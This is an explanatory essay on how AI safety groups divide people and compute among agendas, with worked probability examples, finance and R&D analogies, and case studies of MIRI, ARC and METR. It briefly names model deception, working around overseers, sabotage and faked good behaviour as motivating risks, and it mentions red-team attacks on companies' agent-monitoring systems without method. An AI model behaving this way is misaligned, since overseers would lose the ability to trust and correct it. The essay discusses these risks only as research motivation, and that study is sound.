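# How AI safety organizations divide people and compute among competing research agendas

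## What does a safety organization allocate when it chooses between research agendas?

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing large, unintended harms. For example, a model might deceive its users or work around the staff meant to oversee it. These worries grow as models become more capable. Researchers do this work at the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in nonprofit institutes, universities and government bodies. They share a broad aim but disagree about much else, including which problem will turn out to matter and which methods will still work on systems far more capable than today's.

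A research agenda is a line of AI safety research with its own problem, methods and account of how success would make AI safer. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, describes dozens of them. No organization can pursue them all, so each must decide how many people and how much compute an agenda gets. Compute is the processor time used to train, run and study AI models. An organization's portfolio is the set of agendas it supports at one time, along with the share of people and compute each receives.

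Most of the organizations that face this choice are very small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 70 technical safety groups, with about 620 full-time staff at the active ones, and 56 of the 70 have twelve people or fewer. The count is rough and probably low. It includes 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, while UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the web page of a grant fund, reports over 100 technical recruits there. The *Shallow review* counts more than 500 people, "in some sense", working on a single activity at the large companies, adjusting the behaviour of existing models. The total depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher, but under any definition there would probably be a few big groups and many very small ones.

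### The main agendas

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The ambitious version of this work aims to recover, piece by piece, the algorithm a model has learned. A more pragmatic version uses internal signals to solve a specific problem, such as catching misuse. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features that people may be able to understand. Another is a linear probe, a much simpler tool that is trained to classify whether one property, such as harmful intent, is present in the same activity.

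Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge on their own. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes its aim as letting weak overseers give strong systems good incentives during training. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend convincingly than a false one.

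Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do when it has the chance, such as whether it sabotages a task. Monitoring means that people or other models watch a model for signs of misbehaviour while it works, often by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

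Theorists work mostly with mathematics and concepts. Some try to prove that a safety method would succeed given enough data and computing power, and others try to define exactly what it means for a system to have a goal. Many portfolios also include AI control.

### What is scarce

Money matters, but a well-funded organization can still lack senior researchers who can supervise others. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described this shortage. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, so organizations turn away promising newcomers even when they could pay them. Some large organizations could supervise more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. MATS Research acknowledges that the interviews are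 a collection of impressions, though they come from the people who do the hiring.

There is a separate shortage of engineers. According to the same interviews, exploring a new safety idea and building it into a product are distinct jobs at the frontier companies. Building it into a product takes years of industry experience and familiarity with the company's own systems, because a change that reduces harmful outputs must not make the model worse at coding or at following instructions. Companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineering staff, so a nonprofit that decides to put a method into production can't simply hire people to do it.

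Agendas vary enormously in how much compute they need, and a theorist may need hardly any. Anthropic pays its training programme's fellows $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, and gives each around $15,000 a month for compute, so an empirical researcher's compute costs nearly as much as their pay. Compute is scarce outside the companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

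A company has far more compute, and more competition for it. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% of that going to final training runs. A safety team at such a company does not necessarily have a claim on this compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides a committed stock of compute among customers, safety research and capability research (making models more able). In that model, any extra compute for safety has to come from customers or capability research.

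Access to frontier models is a resource in its own right. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into black-box access, where an evaluator sends questions and reads answers; grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the internals; and white-box access, which opens the internals fully and allows further training. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and they get it for days when they would want weeks. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a tight schedule for an evaluation team. Black-box access is useless to an interpretability team, which needs the internals and so usually works with models whose weights are public. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools that helps outsiders study the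 internals of its open model Gemma 3.

Leaders' attention is the resource most easily left out of a budget. Someone has to read what each agenda produces, judge its quality and decide what comes next. MATS Research's interviewees called this skill research taste, and the organization ranks it as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. An extra agenda takes up some of the leaders' attention even if a donor pays for the staff and processors.

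None of these resources converts readily into another. A grant doesn't produce a senior mentor within the year, and a thousand more processors won't give researchers access to a closed model. A portfolio that looks balanced in salaries may therefore be limited by a shortage of one resource, for example if only one person can supervise two of its three agendas.

AI is changing how much human research time compute can replace. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and flattery of the user's opinions. The agents proposed and tested training methods, trying to raise scores on a set of public benchmarks. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method of their own, and their ideas covered seven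 of the ten problems. The agents' best method outperformed the humans' on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, compared with $150 an hour for a human. Starting the agents from the humans' ideas did not improve their results.

The comparison was uneven because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure overstates their typical performance because it is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Even so, a cost gap of that size matters for allocation, because it applies only to research where progress can be scored. Chen and colleagues class scalable oversight among the tasks that are hard to supervise. An organization that buys cheap AI labour will get more from it in some agendas than in others, and will still need people to choose the benchmarks. The interviewees at MATS Research expected demand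 for junior technical work to fall within two to five years and demand for judgement to rise. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the main limit on automated alignment research is institutional capacity, not model ability. If that is right, automation worsens the existing shortage of senior people.

### Four levels of decision

A team decides which project to do next. Google DeepMind's amplified oversight team, for example, puts most of its effort into debate experiments and less into theory. The leader of such a team knows everyone in it and sees the results first-hand.

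An organization decides which teams exist and how large they are. Shah and Farquhar report that Google DeepMind's safety group made experimental work on monitoring a priority about two years before their summary, and that it has since opened a new area for aligning its current Gemini models. Organizations reason about such choices in different ways. Anthropic, for example, has planned around three scenarios for how hard safety will be.

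A funder chooses among the organizations and people seeking its money, but it can't reassign their staff. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, the biggest philanthropic funder in the area, gave about $400 million in 2025 and would give about $1 billion in 2026, though these are best guesses from public information. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the funder's technical team accounted for over $150 million in 2025. Some funders also provide other scarce resources. In their first round, UK AISI and its partners awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects and also offered computing credits and expert researchers' time. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that they deliberately chose areas they thought the safety community underrated. That policy is more natural for a funder surveying the whole field than for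 an institute whose staff already specialize in one kind of work.

Nobody decides how the field as a whole distributes its effort. The distribution results from many separate choices, and for a long time people knew little about it. Gavin, who introduced the first of the annual reviews in 2023, began by complaining that nobody can optimise an allocation without knowing the current one. The same review included a low-confidence guess that the ambitious kind of interpretability "probably has its share of people by now". Even if that was correct, a good interpretability institute should not necessarily have switched to something else, since its people might have been much less useful elsewhere. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in 2017 for treating the field's approaches as a portfolio. A field can be well diversified in that sense even if every institute in it works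 on only one approach.

### Why the choice is hard

Capability researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change something and try again. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety researchers mostly lack this quick feedback. They want to know whether a very capable system, out in the world, will act against people's wishes, but they can't safely put it in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Instead, they use honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker systems as proxies. Someone then has to judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts the way the capable system will behave. Bowkis and colleagues include steering research and dividing resources between directions among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

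Other sciences have lost time to bad judgement of this sort and recovered. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to drop it. With advanced AI, the error might come to light only after a company has released a dangerous system because of a mistaken safety assessment, and there may be no chance to correct it. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that it is often uncertain how well even current safeguards prevent harm.

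How bad the problem is depends on how much today's models reveal about later ones. Shah and Farquhar think current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will soon speed up AI research that progress on current models has a good chance of carrying over. Bowkis and colleagues stress that researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than humans, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch, and that the methods may fail on stronger models. The two views are compatible, since they concern systems of different strength, but they have different implications for allocation. On the first view, an organization can treat this year's results as real feedback and move people accordingly. On the second, a disappointing year for debate or theory is weak evidence against it, and a successful year for a method that works on small models is weak evidence for that method.

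When feedback is weak, effort also shifts towards work that produces visible results. Shah and Farquhar write that a project in alignment evaluations is usually "either important or tractable, but not both". They consider automated auditing, in which one model probes another for bad behaviour, easy to make progress on, but are unsure whether it matters for the most serious risks. They think an evaluation that a deceptive model could not fool would matter a great deal, but see little prospect of building one. A leader who rewards published results will therefore drift towards auditing without deciding to.

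### A twelve-person institute

A hypothetical institute has three senior researchers, six junior researchers and three engineers. It puts six people on interpretability, four on evaluations and two on theory. The theorists are a sixth of the staff but use almost none of the compute, so theory's share of the portfolio depends on whether one counts people or compute.

Concentration means putting most or all of the effort into one agenda. The directors would do this if they put all twelve people on interpretability, and the institute would then be a single-agenda institute. It is now a very small multi-agenda organization, with three agendas under one leadership and an average of one senior person to lead each agenda.

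Diversification means spreading effort over agendas that could succeed or fail for different reasons, so the number of agendas is a poor guide to it. Suppose the institute instead ran a monitor that reads models' chains of thought, an evaluation that searches the same reasoning for plans for sabotage, and a study of how to keep the reasoning legible during training. These are correlated bets because all three assume that future models will go on reasoning in words that people can read. If developers switch to models that reason in internal numbers, all three lose most of their value together.

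If three agendas each have a one-in-five chance of success and those chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If all three succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption, the probability is 20%, the same as for one agenda alone. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem with interpreting evidence, where ten papers each suggest that a model is safe but all ten rest on one unproven theory of how models behave. Google DeepMind's safety group has invested heavily in reading chains of thought, and has also hedged against the loss of readable reasoning. Shah and Farquhar name preparing for models without readable reasoning as a key goal of the group's interpretability work.

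Rebalancing means adjusting the shares as evidence or circumstances change. Suppose that after a year the institute's theory work has stalled and a company offers the institute's evaluators better access to a new model. The directors move both theorists to evaluations, changing the split from six, four and two to six, six and none. For some months the two theorists produce little while they learn the tools, their proofs stay unfinished, and the senior evaluator spends time teaching them instead of doing research. This lost output is the switching cost. It would be smaller for an engineer whose code both teams already use, and larger if one of the theorists was the only person at the institute who could judge whether a proof was sound.

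## When is it better to spread effort than to concentrate it?

Suppose an organization has ten researchers to divide between two promising agendas. Whether to move them later, as results come in, is a separate decision, so assume they stay where they are first assigned. If all ten work on one agenda, it succeeds with probability 0.40. If five work on each, each agenda succeeds with probability 0.25. Assume for now that one success is enough and that the agendas are independent. Both then fail with probability 0.75², or about 0.56, so splitting the researchers gives a 0.44 chance of at least one success, about four percentage points higher than putting all ten on one agenda.

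That margin is slim, and fairly modest changes to the assumptions reverse it. If five people are too few to get very far, each small team might succeed with probability only 0.10. Spreading then gives 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, less than half the full team's chance. Or five people might be plenty, but the two agendas rest on the same assumption and always succeed or fail together. The second agenda then adds nothing, and the organization's chance is only 0.25. These figures are invented, but an organization with real agendas also has to ask how much a team loses when it shrinks and how likely the agendas are to succeed or fail together.

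### Diminishing returns and critical mass

In the first version of the example, the first five researchers on an agenda add 0.25 to its chance of success and the next five add only 0.15. Spreading effort is better only if returns diminish fairly strongly, as they do here. Suppose instead that each researcher had an independent 5% chance of solving the problem alone. Five researchers would have about a 0.23 chance between them, and ten would have about a 0.40 chance whether they formed one team or two. When a team of ten has a 0.40 chance, splitting it is therefore better only if each team of five has more than about a 0.23 chance. This will be true if people on the same agenda partly duplicate each other's work, but not if they make each other more productive.

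There is some evidence from universities on how much colleagues help each other. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, modelled a group's strength as the sum of its members' individual strengths plus a bonus for each pair who interact. Five people form ten pairs and ten people form 45, so strength per head rises with size. Once the group is too big for everyone to interact with everyone else, it breaks into subgroups, and further growth helps much less. Kenna and Berche fitted this model to the British government's 2008 expert assessment of university research and found the break at about 12 or 13 people in applied mathematics and 25 in physics.

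They define critical mass as half of that number, so about six in applied mathematics and 13 in physics. Between critical mass and the break, an extra researcher adds more to a group than to a large group elsewhere. If the chance of success were proportional to a group's strength, five physicists would have less than half the chance of ten. In the example, each group of five would have less than a 0.20 chance, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be less than 0.36, so concentration would be better.

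Computer science is the discipline in the data closest to AI safety research. In *Academic research groups*, Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) report three possible breaks for it, at 11, 33 and 49 people. They suspect that the discipline combines very different kinds of work, from the formal to the empirical. In pure mathematics they found no break among groups of four or more, which puts the critical mass at two people or fewer. On this evidence, two theorists could be a viable team, while five people running large experiments might be too few.

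A director would still be wrong to close every team below critical mass. Berche and colleagues stress that quality doesn't jump at any particular size, that some smaller groups match or outdo some larger ones, and that studies based on citation counts found no threshold. Most real teams would therefore see a more gradual decline than the example's drop from 0.25 to 0.10. The university figures also count everyone active in a discipline at one institution, most of whom work on different problems. For a safety organization, headcount may matter less than whether the team has someone senior enough to lead it.

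### Correlated agendas

In practice, the success of different agendas is usually partly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the two agendas' success, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.4375 − 0.1875ρ. This falls to 0.40 when ρ is 0.2, so even a weak correlation cancels the benefit of spreading effort.

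Nobody can measure ρ for safety agendas, because there is no long record of successes and failures to calculate it from. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) instead listed seven conditions that might defeat seven techniques for making AI systems safe, and judged which techniques each condition would defeat.

The techniques that require the fewest resources to use turned out to share almost all their weaknesses. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings guide a model's training; a variant where an AI gives the ratings; and weak-to-strong generalization, where a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All of them are at risk of failing if a model learns early on to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing one. An organization that assigned a team to each of these three would therefore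 diversify very little.

Debate overlaps much less with representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, both clearly fail under only one shared condition, which is that good behaviour learned in training carries over badly to new situations. But six of the seven techniques fail under that condition, so almost any portfolio of them still carries some risk that they will fail together. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the table's entries are their own judgements, not experimental results.

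They conclude that research should often favour techniques whose failures differ from those of the leading ones, even if the techniques are individually less reliable. For example, if two agendas each have a 0.25 chance of success and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.34. Replacing one with an independent agenda that has only a 0.15 chance of success raises that chance to 0.36.

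Agendas can also be correlated because the same people run them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers reviewed by the same people share those people's biases. Two teams in one organization usually answer to the same leaders, who hired both and decide what counts as good work in each. Their results may therefore be less independent than their technical differences suggest.

### Substitutes and complements

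The calculation so far applies when the organization needs only one of the two agendas to succeed, which makes them substitutes. If it needs both, they are complements, and a different calculation applies.

| Division of the ten researchers | Chance of success if one agenda is enough | Chance of success if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten on one agenda | 0.40 | 0 |
| Five and five, independent | 0.44 | 0.06 |
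| Five and five, below critical mass | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Five and five, always succeeding or failing together | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the agendas are complements, neglecting either one guarantees failure, so the organization has to cover both. Correlation between their outcomes now helps, because success on one agenda is worth something only if the other succeeds too. The 0.06 chance of success is still poor, and the organization may improve it by relying on another group for one of the agendas. If that group already has an independent 0.25 chance on the second agenda, putting all ten people on the first gives a joint chance of 0.40 × 0.25, or 0.10.

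Debate and iterated amplification are roughly substitutes. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result. Both methods are meant to train AIs reliably on tasks too hard for people to judge directly, so a company that had one working well would need the other less. Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own, is a more radical substitute because it would replace much of how companies now build models.

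Evaluations are closer to complements of nearly every other agenda. A method for training models to be honest is of limited use without a test that shows whether it worked, and the test can't make a model honest on its own. Monitoring similarly helps only if staff can respond to what a monitor catches.

Many pairs don't fit neatly into either category. On Dung and Mai's analysis, debate could expose a model that fakes good behaviour, which representation engineering might miss. Representation engineering could catch a model that has turned broadly malicious after narrow training on insecure code, which debate probably wouldn't prevent. A developer needs both methods if both dangers are real, and if only one is, it doesn't yet know which method it needs. Either way, there is a case for working on both, provided each team is large enough to make progress.

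### What carries over from finance

People often defend a spread of research agendas by comparing it to an investment portfolio. The comparison goes back to *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952), which argues that investors diversify because they dislike variance, the spread of possible returns around the average, and will give up some expected return to reduce it. Diversifying seems sensible for them, but an investor who cares only about expected return should put everything into the security with the highest one. A portfolio's expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns of its securities, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

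Diversification removes less variance when the holdings move together. Markowitz's example was a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which is less diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), he added that if holdings tend to move together, returns will vary widely however many an investor buys. This part of the theory applies directly to research agendas.

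The reason for diversifying applies less well to an organization trying to prevent a catastrophe, which has little use for a steady supply of moderately good results. Such an organization could reasonably care only about its chance of success and not about variance. That alone doesn't justify putting everyone on the best agenda, because spreading effort worked better in the opening example, where only the chance of success counted.

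Research pays off differently from a portfolio of securities. Markowitz assumed that a security's return doesn't depend on how much of it the investor holds, but the tenth researcher on an agenda may add much less than the fifth, or much more. An investor's returns also add up, so a bad holding lowers the total, whereas a research organization can often discard its failures and use only its best result.

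### When only the best result counts

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, base their theory on the idea that society gains from the best of several competing inventions, while making the same discovery a second time adds nothing. They conclude that it is usually worth running several projects at once, unless returns increase so strongly with scale that a single project is better.

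Variance becomes an advantage when an organization can run several projects and keep the best result. Dasgupta and Maskin compare a safe project, whose quality will fall anywhere between 4 and 5, with a risky one that will fall anywhere between 3 and 6. Both average 4.5, so an organization that can run only one project has no reason to prefer either. If it runs two independent projects and keeps the better result, two safe projects give 4.67 on average, one of each gives 4.89, and two risky ones give 5. The extra bad outcomes do little harm because the organization discards most of them. *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1986) reaches a similar conclusion for a single project carried out over time, finding that a riskier project is always preferable to a safe one of the same expected difficulty.

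Dasgupta and Maskin mainly studied rivals who choose their own projects when the winner takes the whole reward. They found that the rivals take too much risk in many cases, and that they choose projects that are too similar. Moving away from a rival's approach raises the chance that somebody will succeed if the mover fails, but the rival collects that benefit. This result depends on unusual approaches costing more or being less likely to work, because otherwise everyone would choose a different approach.

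The model describes separate firms, but something similar could happen inside one organization. Team leaders who compete for credit may all move towards the approach that currently looks best. A director benefits whichever team succeeds, so they have a reason to keep the agendas further apart than the leaders would choose. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) made a related argument about the whole field, that somebody is more likely to be right if teams work from different assumptions.

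### Paying for several prototypes

Economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied when to pay for several attempts at the same thing. Richard Nelson's 1961 article used the example of a new fighter aircraft, which Scherer works through again in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Testing then shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a probability of 0.4, needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months.

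With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance that at least one design is good rises to 0.64. The expected cost falls to $88 million, even though the Air Force pays for an extra prototype, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. A third prototype saves more time but raises the cost slightly, and it is worth having if each month of delay costs $1 million.

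Scherer finds two weaknesses in this analysis. Nelson treated delay as a fixed monthly cost, when the real loss is the benefit the finished aircraft would have provided in the meantime. Nelson also left out the option of trying designs one after another. Testing up to three in sequence lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but raises the expected time to 65.7 months. Parallel work is therefore mainly a way to save time, which matters more to a safety organization if it expects dangerous systems soon.

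*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) lists three conditions that favour parallel projects: the advance sought is large, it is very unclear which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The atomic bomb programme met at least the first two. According to Scherer, the US authorities began with five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. The apparent ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifugal separation was among the favourites in December 1941 but proved so difficult that the authorities cancelled its plant within a year.

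In safety research, the equivalent of a prototype is a few people spending several months on a new agenda before anyone commits a full team to it. Scherer's later calculations suggest that trying more approaches is worthwhile when success is more valuable and when each attempt is less likely to succeed. But *Optimal parallel funding of research and development projects* (1999) describes the danger of spreading resources too thinly across too many teams, which will usually happen quickly in a small organization.

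### Recognizing the best result

Both arguments depend on someone being able to tell a good result from a bad one. If the Air Force learned nothing from its tests, a second prototype would raise the expected cost from $90 million to $100 million and save no time. If an organization had to choose blindly between two research results, the result it chose would have an average quality of 4.5, however risky the projects were.

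The assumption also matters a lot in the opening example. With five researchers on each agenda, the chance that exactly one succeeds is 0.375, and the organization must then choose which method to rely on. If it chooses at random, its overall chance of relying on a method that works is 0.25. To match the concentrated team's 0.40, it has to choose correctly nine times out of ten. That is hard to do in a field where feedback is so weak, and a wrong choice could itself do harm.

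Poor feedback also weakens the case for risky projects. In *The optimal management of research portfolios*, Bardsley argues that risky projects are harder to supervise because a manager who sees a failure can't easily tell bad luck from poor work. Research managers should therefore be averse to risk and hold a balanced portfolio, he concludes, though for different reasons from an investor's. Dasgupta and Maskin assumed that this problem doesn't arise, so Bardsley's argument doesn't refute theirs, but it probably describes a safety organization's position better.

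### Conditions that favour each choice

Concentration should usually be a small organization's default. In the opening example, spreading gains four percentage points at best, but loses 15 if the agendas are correlated and 21 if the teams are too small. Spreading also requires a second agenda nearly as good as the first. If five people have a 0.25 chance of success on the first agenda, moving another five to an independent second agenda is justified only if they have more than a 0.20 chance there. The case for concentration is stronger if only one person can lead a team, if the alternatives share the first agenda's main assumption, or if another organization is already doing the complementary work.

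A large organization can gain by splitting its researchers between agendas. Suppose a hundred researchers on one agenda have a 0.50 chance of success and fifty have 0.45, because the second fifty mostly repeat what the others are doing. Splitting the hundred evenly between two independent agendas then gives about a 0.70 chance that at least one succeeds, a gain of 20 percentage points, and both teams are still comfortably large enough. Spreading effort is also more attractive if the organization needs several methods to work together, or if it can learn a lot from a small early attempt. A small institute can make such an attempt without splitting its staff in half, by giving one or two people a few months on a second agenda whose early results its leaders would know how to judge.

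## What do institutes built around one agenda gain and risk?

Some institutes have put nearly all their people into one agenda, and a few have written candidly about how it went. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent years on mathematical research into AI safety, gave up on its main line of work in 2020, and now concentrates on policy and communications. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), also in Berkeley, looks for formal explanations of how AI models behave. A second ARC team, which tested models for dangerous abilities, left in 2023 to become a separate organization. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, is trying to build an AI without goals.

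### What MIRI gained from focus

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of making such AI safe. From 2013 its main research was agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals. Textbook models place an agent outside its environment, like a player looking down at a chessboard. A real AI would be a small part of the world it reasons about, and would have to reason about itself. MIRI's best-known result in agent foundations, logical induction, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved.

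In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares, called the aim of this work "deconfusion", which roughly means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI's researchers shared this goal, though most outsiders found it strange for a safety institute. Researchers who already agree on what counts as a good question can spend their time answering it. Soares also thought some confusions can be resolved only after earlier ones, so a small group working in sequence could get further than a large one. The model was Michael Faraday, who recorded intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations.

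Focus also simplified hiring in one respect, since applicants knew what they would be working on and each new researcher added to the same body of knowledge. But few people were suitable. MIRI had long looked for an extremely close match in research taste. When MATS advertised places with a mentor in theoretical work, it described an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. MIRI hoped that its newest research, which involved building software to test ideas, would let it hire good engineers from many backgrounds. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), it had added three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a noted developer in the programming language Haskell.

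The other gain was patience. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its researchers worried that a deep insight about safety might also help someone build more powerful AI. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where they could wait until they had an idea to decide whether it was safe to share. They also no longer had to justify half-formed intuitions to a wide audience. The people who reported these benefits wanted the policy, but their account is believable, especially for work that might take a decade to produce anything an outsider could use.

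### Nearly four years to recognize a failure

MIRI's private research began in 2017. Developers train modern AI models by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a huge number of internal values to improve the output, and nobody fully understands the resulting models. MIRI wanted to build AI on an entirely different foundation, as broadly useful as gradient descent but transparent from the start. In November 2018 Soares wrote that none of the staff involved expected the research "to die soon", and the review published the following May called 2018 a great year. By December 2019 MIRI was reporting steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares announced that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

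Four years isn't unreasonable for basic research, and few organizations announce a failure so plainly. MIRI's documents suggest why the failure was hard to see sooner. In 2018 Soares acknowledged that outsiders would have to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them. The same update listed the drawbacks of secrecy, most of which MIRI expected to face in full. They included less scientific feedback from visitors and other researchers, and more difficulty for donors in deciding whether the work deserved support.

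MIRI had been more open about its older agenda. Its *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018) compared past forecasts of the institute's progress with the results. In 2016, MIRI had expected little progress on how a system could trust a smarter successor and a lot on how a system could learn human values. The opposite happened, and MIRI pointed out that a new way of grouping the topics made its forecasts look better than they had been. Outsiders could not make the same comparison for research they weren't allowed to see.

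The conditions that let MIRI be patient also made it slower to notice trouble. In a larger organization, another team would probably have been asking for the same engineers, and the leaders would have had to defend their choice every year. An institute with one main agenda has no internal competition of this kind. Drug companies with only one product also tend to keep weak projects going.

Soares was unsure whether MIRI's project had failed because the team carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the theory was wrong. The reason matters to other researchers, who should avoid the theory if it was wrong but might reasonably try again if the execution was poor.

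### Nowhere to move people

MIRI was never a pure single-agenda institute, and on paper it had a small portfolio of agendas. MIRI (2016) planned to divide its time between agent foundations and a new agenda, led by Jessica Taylor, on advanced machine learning. In 2017 it began exploring new directions while continuing with agent foundations.

The two lines of research were poorly diversified, though. Soares warned readers in 2018 that if they weren't excited about logical induction, they probably wouldn't be excited by the new research. Both lines needed a small group of theorists to understand how minds work before somebody built a dangerous one. They also ended for much the same reason, since expecting advanced AI sooner counted against both. The leaders gave up on the 2017 research partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive, and on agent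 foundations in 2024 because they doubted it would produce significant results in time.

When the 2017 research failed, some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Others tried to rescue the research, and others began exploring something new. MIRI considered becoming a home for "a more diverse portfolio of projects". The easiest way to do that would have been to take up other groups' agendas, but MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about almost all of them and said whatever they did next was unlikely to resemble the work popular elsewhere.

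Many institutes built around one agenda would probably struggle to switch if it failed. People tend to found a focused institute because they believe everyone else is missing the central problem. If their own solution fails, they may still believe that, and established agendas will look no better to them than before. The institute would then have staff with skills that other agendas could use, but leaders who don't want to use them that way.

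After two years of searching, MIRI changed course in 2023 and announced its new strategy in January 2024. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development. A colleague named Lisa disagreed in a footnote to the January announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that it should do more technical and experimental work to support regulation. MIRI did build a technical governance team, which has studied, for example, whether the computing power used for frontier AI can be monitored, but this was new work that mostly needed new people.

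MIRI tries to avoid tying its identity to any one strategy, and it has changed its main focus several times in 24 years. Other people's expectations change more slowly. When MIRI reported on its new direction in mid-2024, one reader asked whether an organization calling for a global ban on research into machine intelligence could keep the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### ARC splits in two

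ARC had two agendas until 2023. Paul Christiano ran its theoretical research, and Beth Barnes ran ARC Evals (now METR), which tested what AI models could do and worked with companies on how to evaluate them. According to an early METR page, the project was "largely siloed" from ARC's other work, although Christiano advised it.

ARC's evaluations team announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and by early December it was a separate nonprofit, METR. METR describes its years at ARC as an incubation period. The split turned an organization with two agendas into two focused ones, apparently without much disruption, because the evaluators already had their own leader and work.

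The two halves, ARC and METR, need different things. ARC needs people who can do original mathematics, and it can test many ideas on paper. METR needs engineers, long evaluation tasks and the cooperation of AI companies. METR must also convince the public that those companies don't control its findings, so it takes no funding from them, though it does use large amounts of free model access. An evaluator can follow a rule like that more easily if it doesn't also have a theory team to fund.

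By 2026 METR had become prominent. In March a staff member reported spending three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and finding several new vulnerabilities. METR's president testified to the US Senate in September, and in October METR published similar work on OpenAI's system. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists. In August 2026 METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly nine times what MIRI expected to spend all year.

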